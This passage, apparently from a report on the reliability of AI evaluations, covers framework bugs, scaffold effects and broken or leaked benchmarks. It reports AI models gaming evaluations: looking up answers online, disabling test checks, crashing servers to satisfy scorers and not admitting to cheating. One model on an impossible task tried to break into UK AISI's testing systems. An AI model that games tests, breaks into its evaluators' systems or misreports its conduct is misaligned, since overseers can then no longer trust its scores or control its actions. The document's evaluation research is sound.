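(20 / 500) × (1 − q) × 100 = 4(1 − q) percentage points.

A model that would have failed all twenty gains 4 points, and one that would have answered half correctly gains 2. Weak models gain more than strong ones, so the fault also narrows the gaps between their scores.

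Suppose that a model can correctly answer 240 of the questions, none of them among the faulty twenty, so its score should be 48%. If three assessors run the faulty version of the test, then, leaving aside chance variation between runs, all three will report 52%, and the average of their results will also be 52%.

The harm is greater if a reader treats the three reports as independent. For a single test of 500 questions, the usual 95% range around 52% is about 47.6% to 56.4%, which includes the true figure. A reader who treats the three reports as 1,500 separate questions would narrow the range to 49.5% to 54.5%, which excludes the true figure, and would become more confident in a wrong answer. If a safety policy set its warning level at 50%, all three reports would also have put the model above it.

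The library's comparison with published scores might not help. If the 5% tolerance means percentage points, a difference of 4 passes.

### Settings that nobody chose

Even when shared software works as its developers intended, its defaults (the settings that apply unless the user picks others) can push assessors in the same direction. In Inspect, if an evaluator asks for a grader model without naming one, the model under test grades its own answers. Evaluators can change this with a few words in the command, but any two who don't will both have let the model grade itself. A model that misunderstands a question may well accept an answer based on the same misunderstanding.

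Inspect's defaults also change. Until September 2026, if several grader models disagreed about an answer, Inspect took the most common mark and broke ties by the order in which the evaluator had listed the graders. It now requires a strict majority by default and leaves an answer unscored if there is none. Suppose two graders mark 100 answers. They agree that 60 are right and 20 are wrong, and the first grader marks the other 20 right while the second marks them wrong. The old rule gives a score of 80%. The new rule drops the 20 disputed answers, so the score is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Both rules are reasonable, but two assessors using different versions could report scores five points apart, and two using the same version would agree because they share a rule, regardless of how the model performed.

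Some defaults affect how well the model performs, not just how it is scored. When an agent's conversation grows too long, Inspect can replace the earlier part with a summary. In September, UK AISI made those summaries more detailed. An agent on a long hacking task might do better with the new summaries because they keep more of the earlier conversation.

Example code can also act as a default. Inspect's tutorial has a hacking task that allows the agent three attempts and 30 messages, and a busy evaluator may copy those limits with the rest of the code. In research summarized on its *Blog* (2026), UK AISI found that raising a similar limit, the cap on an agent's computing budget, changed both individual models' scores and how fast the best models appeared to be improving.

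Users report bugs when something goes wrong, but a poor default setting may never prompt a complaint. If most assessors keep the default, their results will agree and it will look like the normal way to run a test.

### A precedent from brain imaging

Neuroscientists have already faced a similar problem. Functional MRI scans track changes in blood flow to show which parts of the brain are active. The analysis software divides each scan into small cubes and looks for clusters of neighboring cubes that seem active together. It then estimates how big a cluster could arise by chance.

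In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested the three most common programs for analysing fMRI brain scans, using scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They formed random groups from these scans and had the software look for the effects of a task that nobody had done, so anything it found was a false alarm. False alarms should have appeared in 5% of the analyses, but with some settings they appeared in as many as 70%.

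The main cause was an assumption about how closely neighboring points in a scan resemble each other, which did not fit real scans. Different teams had written the three programs, but all three relied on versions of this assumption, so a researcher who checked a result by switching programs could have confirmed a false alarm. One of the programs also had a bug that went unnoticed for 15 years, which researchers would have avoided by using a different program.

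The paper originally overstated the problem, saying that its findings called some 40,000 studies into question, which was close to the size of the whole field. Nichols soon estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the settings most prone to the error, and the journal issued a correction that removed the larger figure. Even among those 3,500, a strong result could survive a proper analysis. Assuming that a bug listed in Inspect's changelog affected every Inspect user could lead to a similar overestimate.

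Eklund and his colleagues found the problem by giving the software data for which they knew the right answer, and this method also works well for AI evaluations. An evaluator can replace the tested model with a dummy that always replies with nonsense, such as the mock model that Inspect includes. In the 500-question test, the dummy should score zero but would score 4%, which would prompt someone to look for the cause. This check wouldn't expose the Gemini fault, which arose in the connection to a real model. A second framework is more useful for finding that kind of fault, and METR's move from Vivaria gave it a chance to compare two.

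### More users and saved logs

Private software also has faults, and fewer people to find them. Apollo's old framework relied on Apollo's own staff for this, while Inspect has had more than 240 contributors. One of UK AISI's engineers told Arcadia Impact that bug reports from users of the library had been very useful in guiding work on Inspect itself. Inspect's changelog looks alarming partly because UK AISI publishes it, whereas outsiders could not see a private framework's faults even if it had just as many.

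This is a good argument for sharing, but it is stronger for some faults than for others. A test that crashes gets reported the same day. Users of Inspect Evals also told Arcadia Impact about silent failures, such as badly configured tools and undetected cheating. Sometimes an update to software that a test relied on had changed how the test worked without anyone noticing. Extra users find these faults only if they look for them, and an assessor who trusts the library because everyone else uses it has less reason to look.

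Arcadia Impact reported that users ran their own quality checks because they didn't fully trust the library's tests, and it regarded this as wasted time and duplicated effort. That is true from the maintainers' perspective, but these duplicate checks are much of what a second assessor contributes when it runs the same test on the same software. If the library became good enough that everyone stopped checking it, it would have fewer faults, but those that remained would affect every assessor who used it.

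Saved logs are the other defense. A log contains the model's answers, so an evaluator can apply a corrected scorer to them without running the model again, and Inspect has a command for this. In brain research, by contrast, Eklund and his colleagues complained that poor archiving made it unlikely that anyone could redo the doubtful analyses.

Rescoring would completely repair the empty-target fault but not the Gemini fault, because the missing part of the answer isn't in the log. The evaluator would have to run the test again, and might no longer have access to the model. Apollo, for example, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days.

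Rescoring also relies on the accuracy of the log, which Inspect writes. Until a fix on October 25, the recorded inputs and outputs could change if an agent later edited a message. On October 28, UK AISI released another fix to stop an agent's commands from bypassing transcript recording.

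## Running the same test on different software

Running a test again on different software can sometimes expose a fault in the software that wrote the original log, which rescoring the saved log cannot do. In a paired rerun, the evaluator keeps the model and the tasks the same, changes the framework or the scaffold, and compares the results task by task.

The task-by-task comparison matters because totals hide a lot. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks on one framework and 54 on another. It may have solved 52 tasks on both, 8 only on the first framework and 2 only on the second. Or it may have solved 27 on both, 33 only on the first and 27 only on the second. If b tasks succeed only on the first framework and c only on the second, out of n tasks, the difference in scores is (b − c)/n and its standard error is roughly

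√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This comes to 3.1 percentage points in the first case and 7.7 in the second. The six-point gap is therefore hard to attribute to chance when the frameworks disagree about ten tasks, but easy when they disagree about sixty. An evaluator can read through ten disagreements in an afternoon. Sixty disagreements suggest that something other than the model's ability decides which tasks it solves. The model also solved 87 tasks on at least one framework in the second case, compared with 62 in the first, which matters to an evaluator who wants to know what it can do at its best.

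Some of those disagreements would occur even if the software stayed the same. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test in which agents organize scattered information, reports three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra with the same setup. The runs' average scores differed by at most 0.4 points, but the score on an individual task changed by an average of 5.9 points between two runs. An evaluator therefore needs repeat runs on each framework before attributing a changed task result to the software.

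The result can depend on how the evaluator counts repeated runs. *scBench-Long* (2026) gave models 21 biology tasks, three times each, under different scaffolds. GPT-5.4 solved six tasks at least once with the PI scaffold and one with Codex, but the number it solved at least twice was zero with PI and one with Codex. When testing for a dangerous capability, a single success may be enough, which would make PI the more informative scaffold here.

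### Three governments and one arithmetic test

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, to practice testing together. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results. The model is old now, and the institutes knew that two of the tests were too easy to reveal much about it.

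One of the easy tests was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the US run, 94.8% in the UK run and 89.9% in the Singapore run. The institutes then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to output parsing, which is how the software picks the final answer out of the model's text, and to limits on the length of the model's replies. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. This cut the failure rate from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than half of the apparent mistakes in Singapore's run had come from the test setup.

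The institutes looked for a fault because their scores disagreed. If all three had run Singapore's original code, each would have reported about 90%, which wouldn't look odd for school arithmetic.

Shared prompt content may have affected even the corrected scores. The US and Singapore had the most similar prompts, with the same eight worked examples, and their scores were the closest in the exercise, 0.2 points apart. The UK used different examples and scored 1.6 points below the US. This pattern could be due to chance.

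On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, the model scored 73.3 in the UK's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the US's. The institutes deliberately used different prompts. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave basic ones. The nine-point gap therefore doesn't mean that any institute made a mistake, and a common prompt would have hidden how much the prompt mattered. The US score is the better guide to what the model can do with careful prompting, and the others may be closer to what a casual user would get.

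The institutes drew a somewhat different lesson. They discussed settling methods before testing and wanted to work toward common practices. Shared methods would prevent accidental differences, such as in token limits. But they would also have removed the disagreement that led the institutes to the parsing fault, unless at least one institute had written its own parser.

Evaluators can get some of both with little extra work by exchanging saved answers. If Singapore had run its original answers through the American parser, any improvement would have been due to parsing. The rest of the gap would have come from the answers, including any that the token limit had cut short. Fixing the shortened answers required running the model again.

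The exercise used two frameworks, Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, but the published account doesn't show which framework produced which scores. Readers therefore can't tell how much the choice of framework affected the scores.

### When the same name covers different tests

A rerun on different software is paired only if it uses the same questions and scoring rule, not just a benchmark with the same name. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through Inspect and two other popular packages, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness, with the same nominal settings. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the model scored 46.0% with lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% with HELM and 67.7% with Inspect. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it scored 91.0% with HELM and 68.3% with Inspect.

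The packages were measuring different things. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each possible answer. HELM joins each answer to the question and ranks the combinations. Inspect labels the answers A, B, C and D and compares the probabilities of the letters. A model may well assign a low probability to the text of the right answer and still pick the right letter.

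Li and colleagues let each package draw its own 300 questions, so the selections may have differed. Sampling 300 questions typically moves a score by about three points, so different selections are unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points. The experiment used one small model and an old version of Inspect, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap would be for a frontier model today. It does show that two packages can run different tests even when their settings match.

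### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

METR was better placed to compare software because it moved its own tasks from one framework to another. In January 2026 it published time horizons for five models, each run on the same older set of tasks under both Vivaria and Inspect. All five models are well behind today's best, so their horizons are useful here only for comparing the software.

| Model | Horizon under Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon under Inspect (minutes) | Change |
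|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

Every Inspect figure lies within the 95% range for the same model under Vivaria. This is only limited evidence that the two agree, because the ranges include uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks, and both runs used the same tasks. The range for Opus 4.5 under Vivaria was 104 to 1,285 minutes, so the Inspect estimate could have been four times the Vivaria estimate and still fallen within it.

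METR therefore used a paired t-test to compare success rates task by task. The test checks whether the average difference is too large to be chance, given how much the differences vary. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. The other three models showed no significant difference, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, although its horizon was a third longer under Inspect. A strong model's horizon can depend heavily on a few long tasks, which probably explains why Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed so much without a clear change in its average success rate.

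METR also compared the two frameworks' scores on each task across the five models. Only three tasks differed significantly, but with five models per task, only a large and consistent difference would be significant. Scores were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31. If neither framework had an advantage and the tasks were unrelated, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. METR thinks GPT-4o and o3 account for the uneven split, and found no pattern in the tasks with the largest gaps.

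It then ran three of the models on its new, larger set of tasks under both frameworks. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes under Vivaria and 5 under Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. This time, o3 did not do worse under Inspect.

These results are strong evidence against dismissing Inspect users' results because of its long list of bug fixes. METR wrote Vivaria separately, and replacing it with Inspect changed little. If Inspect has a fault that can badly distort scores, either Vivaria has it too or METR's tasks didn't trigger it. METR attributes most of the change between its old and new published horizons to the new tasks and random noise, and a relatively small share to the framework.

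The comparison doesn't show exactly how small the software's effect is, because the scaffold changed too. METR attributes the gaps for GPT-4o and o3 to those models being somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. The comparison also covers only one kind of use. METR's tasks have their own scoring functions, which presumably moved with them to the new software, whereas the 22-point spread on TruthfulQA came from packages that each supplied their own version of the test. An assessor who takes a ready-made benchmark from a framework's library is in the same situation as with TruthfulQA, so can't assume that METR's result applies.

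### Changing only the scaffold

A month later METR kept Inspect and changed the scaffold. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell with METR's own, more general scaffolds. Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in ReAct, the basic scaffold loop. GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe, which has copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step. METR repeatedly resampled its results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, and neither difference was significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

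The rerun also exposed a scoring fault. METR read transcripts from tasks on which the commercial agents did much worse than its own scaffolds. It found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained line breaks or spaces, and rescored them. Checking only tasks with a large difference in scores would miss any correct answer that the code rejected for both the commercial agents and METR's scaffolds.

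On other tasks, Claude Code clearly improves the same model's score. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. How much a scaffold helps depends on the tasks and on which scaffold it replaces. METR points out that people mostly use these commercial agents interactively, whereas in METR's own tasks the model works alone.

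*InfoOrgBench* is evidence that scaffolds have a small effect on scores. Averaged over nine models, each scaffold moved scores by between −0.7 and +0.6 points, while the models' scores spanned 27.2 points. But Claude Haiku 4.5's score varied by 5.3 points between scaffolds. Reuel and colleagues' rule flags a result if one organization's scores for the same model and benchmark differ between setups by more than 5% of the scale. It would flag only Haiku among the nine models. The rule compares only total scores, so it would not flag two scaffolds that got equal scores by succeeding on quite different sets of tasks.

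Averages can also hide large effects in opposite directions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) put questions from four safety benchmarks to six models, both directly and through three scaffolds, and analyzed 60,112 answers. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Two scaffolds lowered the overall share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately, and combines the answers.

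Much of that drop seems to come from the measurement, because map-reduce usually lost the multiple-choice options when it split the questions. When Gringras put the options back for a sample of questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses. On questions about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with it and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

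Gringras also ran a smaller side test on commercial agent software, where a parsing bug moved scores by 32 to 41 points. The scorer treated any standalone capital letter as the model's answer, so it recorded "I" as the answer when a reply began with "I can determine that". Replies through OpenAI's Agents SDK averaged 765 characters, while those through a rival product, CrewAI, were typically a single letter, which the scorer parsed correctly. The two products scored 48 points apart on a test of factual knowledge. Fixing the bug reduced the gap to 15 points, which Gringras also attributes to formatting. The main study used a separate scorer that accepted only the letters offered as options, so the bug didn't affect it.

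### Whether two scaffolds rank models the same way

People often read assessments to learn which of two models is more capable. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how far that ranking would survive a change of scaffold. Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, can be written for a benchmark of n tasks as

ρ = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + S + E/n)

Each letter is a variance. M measures how much models differ overall, T how much they differ in which tasks suit them, and S how much they differ in which scaffold suits them. E is the remaining variation. A ρ near 1 means that two scaffolds would rank the models in nearly the same order, and a ρ near 0 means that the two rankings would be almost unrelated. As the number of tasks grows, ρ approaches M/(M + S), so adding tasks cannot remove disagreement that comes from S.

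Across nine benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The estimates are rough, because six of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds and the other three had three. The 95% range for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, but the range for CORE-Bench Hard starts at 0.631, so the difference between the two is probably real. Many of the models are old, and newer ones could give different figures.

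Differences in the tasks help explain the apparent conflict between the low values and Gringras's 0.5%. Gringras mostly used multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer without a scaffold, whereas a web-browsing agent sees and clicks on pages only through its scaffold. The two sets of figures also measure different things, since a scaffold can reorder the models without changing the average score.

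Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs were very reliable, scoring at least 0.935 on every benchmark. Two assessors who use the same scaffold should therefore tend to agree about which model is ahead. On Online-Mind2Web, they would mostly be agreeing about how well the models work with that scaffold. Even unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of the ranking of the models themselves only from 0.148 to 0.153. An assessor with money for more testing would learn more on this benchmark by trying another scaffold than by adding similar tasks.

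### Faults that move with the test

Gringras's side test contained another bug, and this one made the frameworks' results agree. Some BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer, and the unbiased response is to choose an option such as "not answerable". The code that loaded the questions had left out the answer options, so the four models tested on three commercial frameworks could not choose that response and never did. Agent software therefore appeared to make models far more biased. All three frameworks received the same incomplete prompts, so comparing their results would never have revealed the fault. Gringras found it by reading the prompts.

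Test questions can also measure the wrong thing. The questions that Gringras first registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to test factual knowledge about AI. None of the scaffolds significantly lowered scores on them, which would have looked like robust resistance to sycophancy if Gringras had not noticed the mistake. Gringras then found new questions and kept the old ones as a control.

Changing the framework also leaves any shared calculation, and any error in it, in place. METR published its comparison of Vivaria and Inspect in January 2026, before it corrected the penalty that had inflated the strongest models' horizons. Both sets of figures presumably contained that error, and comparing them did not reveal it.

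New software also doesn't guarantee that the evaluator is testing the right model. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers to the sycophancy questions because Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Gemini 3 Pro, had produced them. The substitution affected the direct questions and all three scaffolds. Evaluators who depend on a developer for access run a similar risk. If the developer gives two of them a version that refuses most hacking requests, both will record low scores, whatever software they use.

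Moving the payroll task from Vivaria to Inspect would not fix the broken middle machine or a risk scenario that leaves out some ways to break in.

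## Checking shared benchmarks and grader models

Finding a fault like the broken middle machine usually requires examining the task itself, and evaluators who do this tend to find many faults. When METR reviewed its 170 software tasks for its January 2026 update, it removed 15 and revised 53, together two in every five. Most of them had a confusing description, a scoring error or an easy way to cheat. For 26 of them, METR changed its estimate of how long the work takes a person. It also added 73 tasks at the same time, so the new time horizons don't show how much the faults had mattered.

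METR owns those tasks and could fix them, but a fault in a public benchmark affects everyone who runs it. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) summarizes a survey of 139 model releases from 2025, which found that 63.2% of the highlighted benchmarks were used by only one developer. But both developers and governments use the popular ones, such as SWE-bench Verified for coding.

### Tests that reject correct answers

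SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python software. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Three experts checked each task before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the fix. For example, one task's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

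The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass these tasks without seeing their hidden requirements, a model that had not seen the requirements could score at most about 84%. Yet in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 89.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. The comparison is loose because CAISI used 489 of the tasks and describes its score as the share of test cases passed, which may give credit for partial fixes. Still, scores that high are a reason to investigate how the models met the hidden requirements.

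OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing. This is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it would miss most tests that accept bad work, because those would mostly be in tasks that models pass.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The engineers found tests that were too easy to pass in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the agents' 4.1%. Both groups reviewed only the flagged tasks, so neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

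Replacing one benchmark with another did not get rid of the problem because both were built the same way. Programmers had written the original descriptions and tests for colleagues, who could ask questions, and the benchmarks' designers turned them into benchmark tasks. An assessor who reports both benchmarks may therefore be reporting results with the same kind of error, even though the tasks differ.

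A simple way to check a scorer is to give it answers whose quality the evaluator already knows. It should pass a correct fix written in an unusual way and fail an incomplete one. Such checks are getting cheaper. According to the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest*, BenchGuard, a tool that uses AI models to audit benchmarks, costs less than $15 a run and found faults that expert reviewers had missed.

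### Environments that don't work

In 2025, an international network of government AI institutes ran its third joint testing exercise. In the cybersecurity strand, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models on the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench and 79 easier ones in Intercode. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench and agents that CAISI had written. CAISI's version reportedly came from the copy in Inspect Evals, so a mistake in that copy could have affected tests at three more government offices.

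The three participants began with the same settings. Each then varied something, such as the token limit, prompt, tools or temperature (which controls how random the model's output is). None of these changes would fix a faulty environment. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the models ran into environment bugs, such as missing or incorrect files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.

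The models might have failed many of those tasks anyway. UK AISI notes that the tasks were still solvable by another route, which more capable models would probably have found. But the bugs leave a wide range of possible scores. If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks and hits a bug on 40% of its 70 failures, 28 failures are in doubt, so its score in a working environment could be from 30% to 58%. If it hits a bug on only 13% of its failures, the range is 30% to 39%.

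Staff from five of the network's members found these shared bugs by reading transcripts for signs of trouble.

Evaluators can catch many such bugs earlier by running a known solution through the environment. Cybench comes with solution scripts, and a script for the payroll task would have stopped at the second computer. Evaluators should repeat this check after every update, since a download that worked last month may no longer be available. A successful run shows only that the intended route works, so a model that tries a different, sensible route could still be missing a program it needs.

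An impossible task can also cause problems besides a wrong score. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that staff had misconfigured so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into UK AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

### Answers that a model can look up

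Cybench takes its challenges from past hacking competitions, and many contestants have posted their solutions online. A model with internet access can find the secret string without hacking anything. CAISI reviewed its old transcripts to see how often this kind of cheating had happened. Hamin and Edelman, who described the review in December 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it.

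| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of transcripts with a successful cheat (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

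The first three rates are too low to change most conclusions. The fourth could matter, because several models found ways around the same few tasks. In CVE-Bench, a model has to attack a server through a particular known flaw, but the scorer checks only for the effect, such as the server no longer responding. CAISI reports that GPT-4o, for example, kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic passed some of the 15 tasks without using the intended flaw. A loophole like this makes every model that finds it look more dangerous, and if an assessor tests several of these models, their results will seem to confirm one another.

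CAISI also found that someone had accidentally left the answer to a Cybench challenge in a configuration file that agents could read. Running the challenge offline would not fix this mistake.

These figures cover only successful cheats, and attempts are much more common. UK AISI counted attempts in its own cyber tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. In UK AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and fewer than half of their answers described it as wrong.

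Two experiments can reveal cheating without anyone spotting it in a transcript. The first runs the same tasks with and without access to the likely source of the answers. NIST cites a case in which performance fell by about 15% once models could no longer reach a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. The second makes the tasks impossible, so that any success must be cheating. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic did this with common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated in most cases.

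A difference between assessors also exposed an ambiguity in a shared benchmark. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its staff learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that those evaluators ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, whereas CAISI allowed it. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow access. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits internet access in cyber tests to software installation and a list of approved sites.

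### Answers that a model remembers

Cutting off internet access does not help if the answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 coding tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. One task required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model identified the software release that introduced the setting.

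OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to elicit them. Another model judged how much each reply revealed, a further check tested whether GPT-5 had itself revealed too much, and people reviewed the strongest examples. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini gave the exact code change and the lines where it belonged.

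So models from three competing companies had seen some of the same answers, probably because all three companies train on public code. Testing a rival's model for comparison doesn't solve this problem. If every model had memorized the same tasks, the absolute scores would be too high, though the ranking might still be right. The ranking would also be wrong if one model had memorized more than the others.

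Asking a model for details that a solver would have no reason to know, such as the wording of a programmer's comment, can prove that it has seen a task. But a model that can't recite those details may still have seen the task and benefit from it. Writing new tasks is more reliable.

### What private tests add

CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro show that a model can trail a competitor by more on private tests than on public ones. On the public SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's model scored 74%, against 79% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The gap grew to 16 points (44% to 60%) on CAISI's private PortBench, where models rewrite software tools in another programming language. It was 17 points on the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning whose tasks only a few outsiders may have seen.

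The difference may not be entirely due to DeepSeek's model having seen the public tasks. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.6 by only 2 points on SWE-bench Verified but by 18 on PortBench, so PortBench seems to spread models out more in general. DeepSeek's model was also 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI has made public, though CAISI estimated that score from a sample. DeepSeek hadn't reported results on that test, so its choice of benchmarks may explain as much of the difference as memorized answers do. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so the same concern about selective reporting doesn't apply to its result.

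The pattern recurred in July 2026. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, placed its GLM-5.2 model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
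| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |

Of the two American models in the middle of the table, Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test but trails it by 17 on the private one. The table doesn't establish whether this reversal comes from memorized answers, faulty public tests or a real difference between fixing software and translating it.

An evaluator could separate these explanations by writing private tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones. A model trained before the public tasks appeared should do about equally well on both sets. If it does, and a newer model does much better on the public set, the newer model has probably memorized answers. PortBench was not built for this purpose, since its tasks differ from those in SWE-bench Verified in what they require as well as in who has seen them.

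Keeping test tasks private doesn't prevent other faults. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench included private tasks, and models still fooled its scorer. As with private software, fewer people can spot the bugs, so the owner has more checking to do. A private test also becomes less private with use. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. The PortBench tasks therefore had to leave CAISI's computers, though that doesn't mean anyone has trained on them.

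Private tests can also give different results. The UK's AI Security Institute found DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with a model five months older, while CAISI in the US put it eight months behind. Both may be right, because the UK figure covers only cyber ability and the US figure covers five subjects.

### Tests that measure something else

A benchmark can have correct answers, a working environment and no leaks, and still not measure what its name suggests. An example is BBQ, the test of social bias that went wrong in Gringras's experiment. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

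Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for such cases by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. The team grouped the benchmarks by what they were designed to measure and calculated how closely the rankings matched, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). It excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or did not reliably read their answers.

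BBQ's accuracy score ranked the models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias, with an average correlation 0.15 higher for reasoning (95% range 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as the only measure of bias for a new commercial model, so several assessments could all find that a model has become less biased when it has only become better at noticing missing information.

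Safety benchmarks with the same label often gave conflicting results. For tests of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, correlations were frequently close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof of poor design, since "bias" may cover several things that don't correlate with each other. But two assessors who both report that a model "passed a refusal test" may have measured different behavior.

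Benchmarks that used a grader model tended to rank the tested models similarly, even when the benchmarks were meant to measure different things. The team checked whether similar rankings were predicted by a shared subject or by shared use of a grader model, and only the grader model predicted them. Two assessors could therefore choose different safety tests and still agree partly because grader models marked both.

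The network's 2025 exercise ran into a related difficulty in its other strand, on fraud and leaks of private information. Some tasks were harmless but left out a detail, so a safe agent would ask for clarification. Under the marking rules, an agent also failed these tasks if it couldn't operate the tools. Such a model would look safer once it learned to use the tools, even if it had become no more careful. Seah and colleagues recommend extra measures to distinguish unsafe behaviour from an inability to use the tools.

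Evaluators can check whether a test is mislabeled by comparing its results with those of a test for what they suspect it measures instead. For example, someone who suspects that a bias test measures reasoning can see whether its results are more like those of other bias tests or those of reasoning tests. Desai and colleagues published their data, so the designer of a new benchmark can make this comparison just by running the benchmark on some of the same models.

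### Two graders in nine languages

Singapore led the fraud and leakage strand. Two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and two other models graded every run as safe or unsafe. People who knew the languages then marked the runs. The organizers had learned from the previous exercise to keep the grader models' verdicts off the main marking sheet, so that the verdicts wouldn't influence the human markers.

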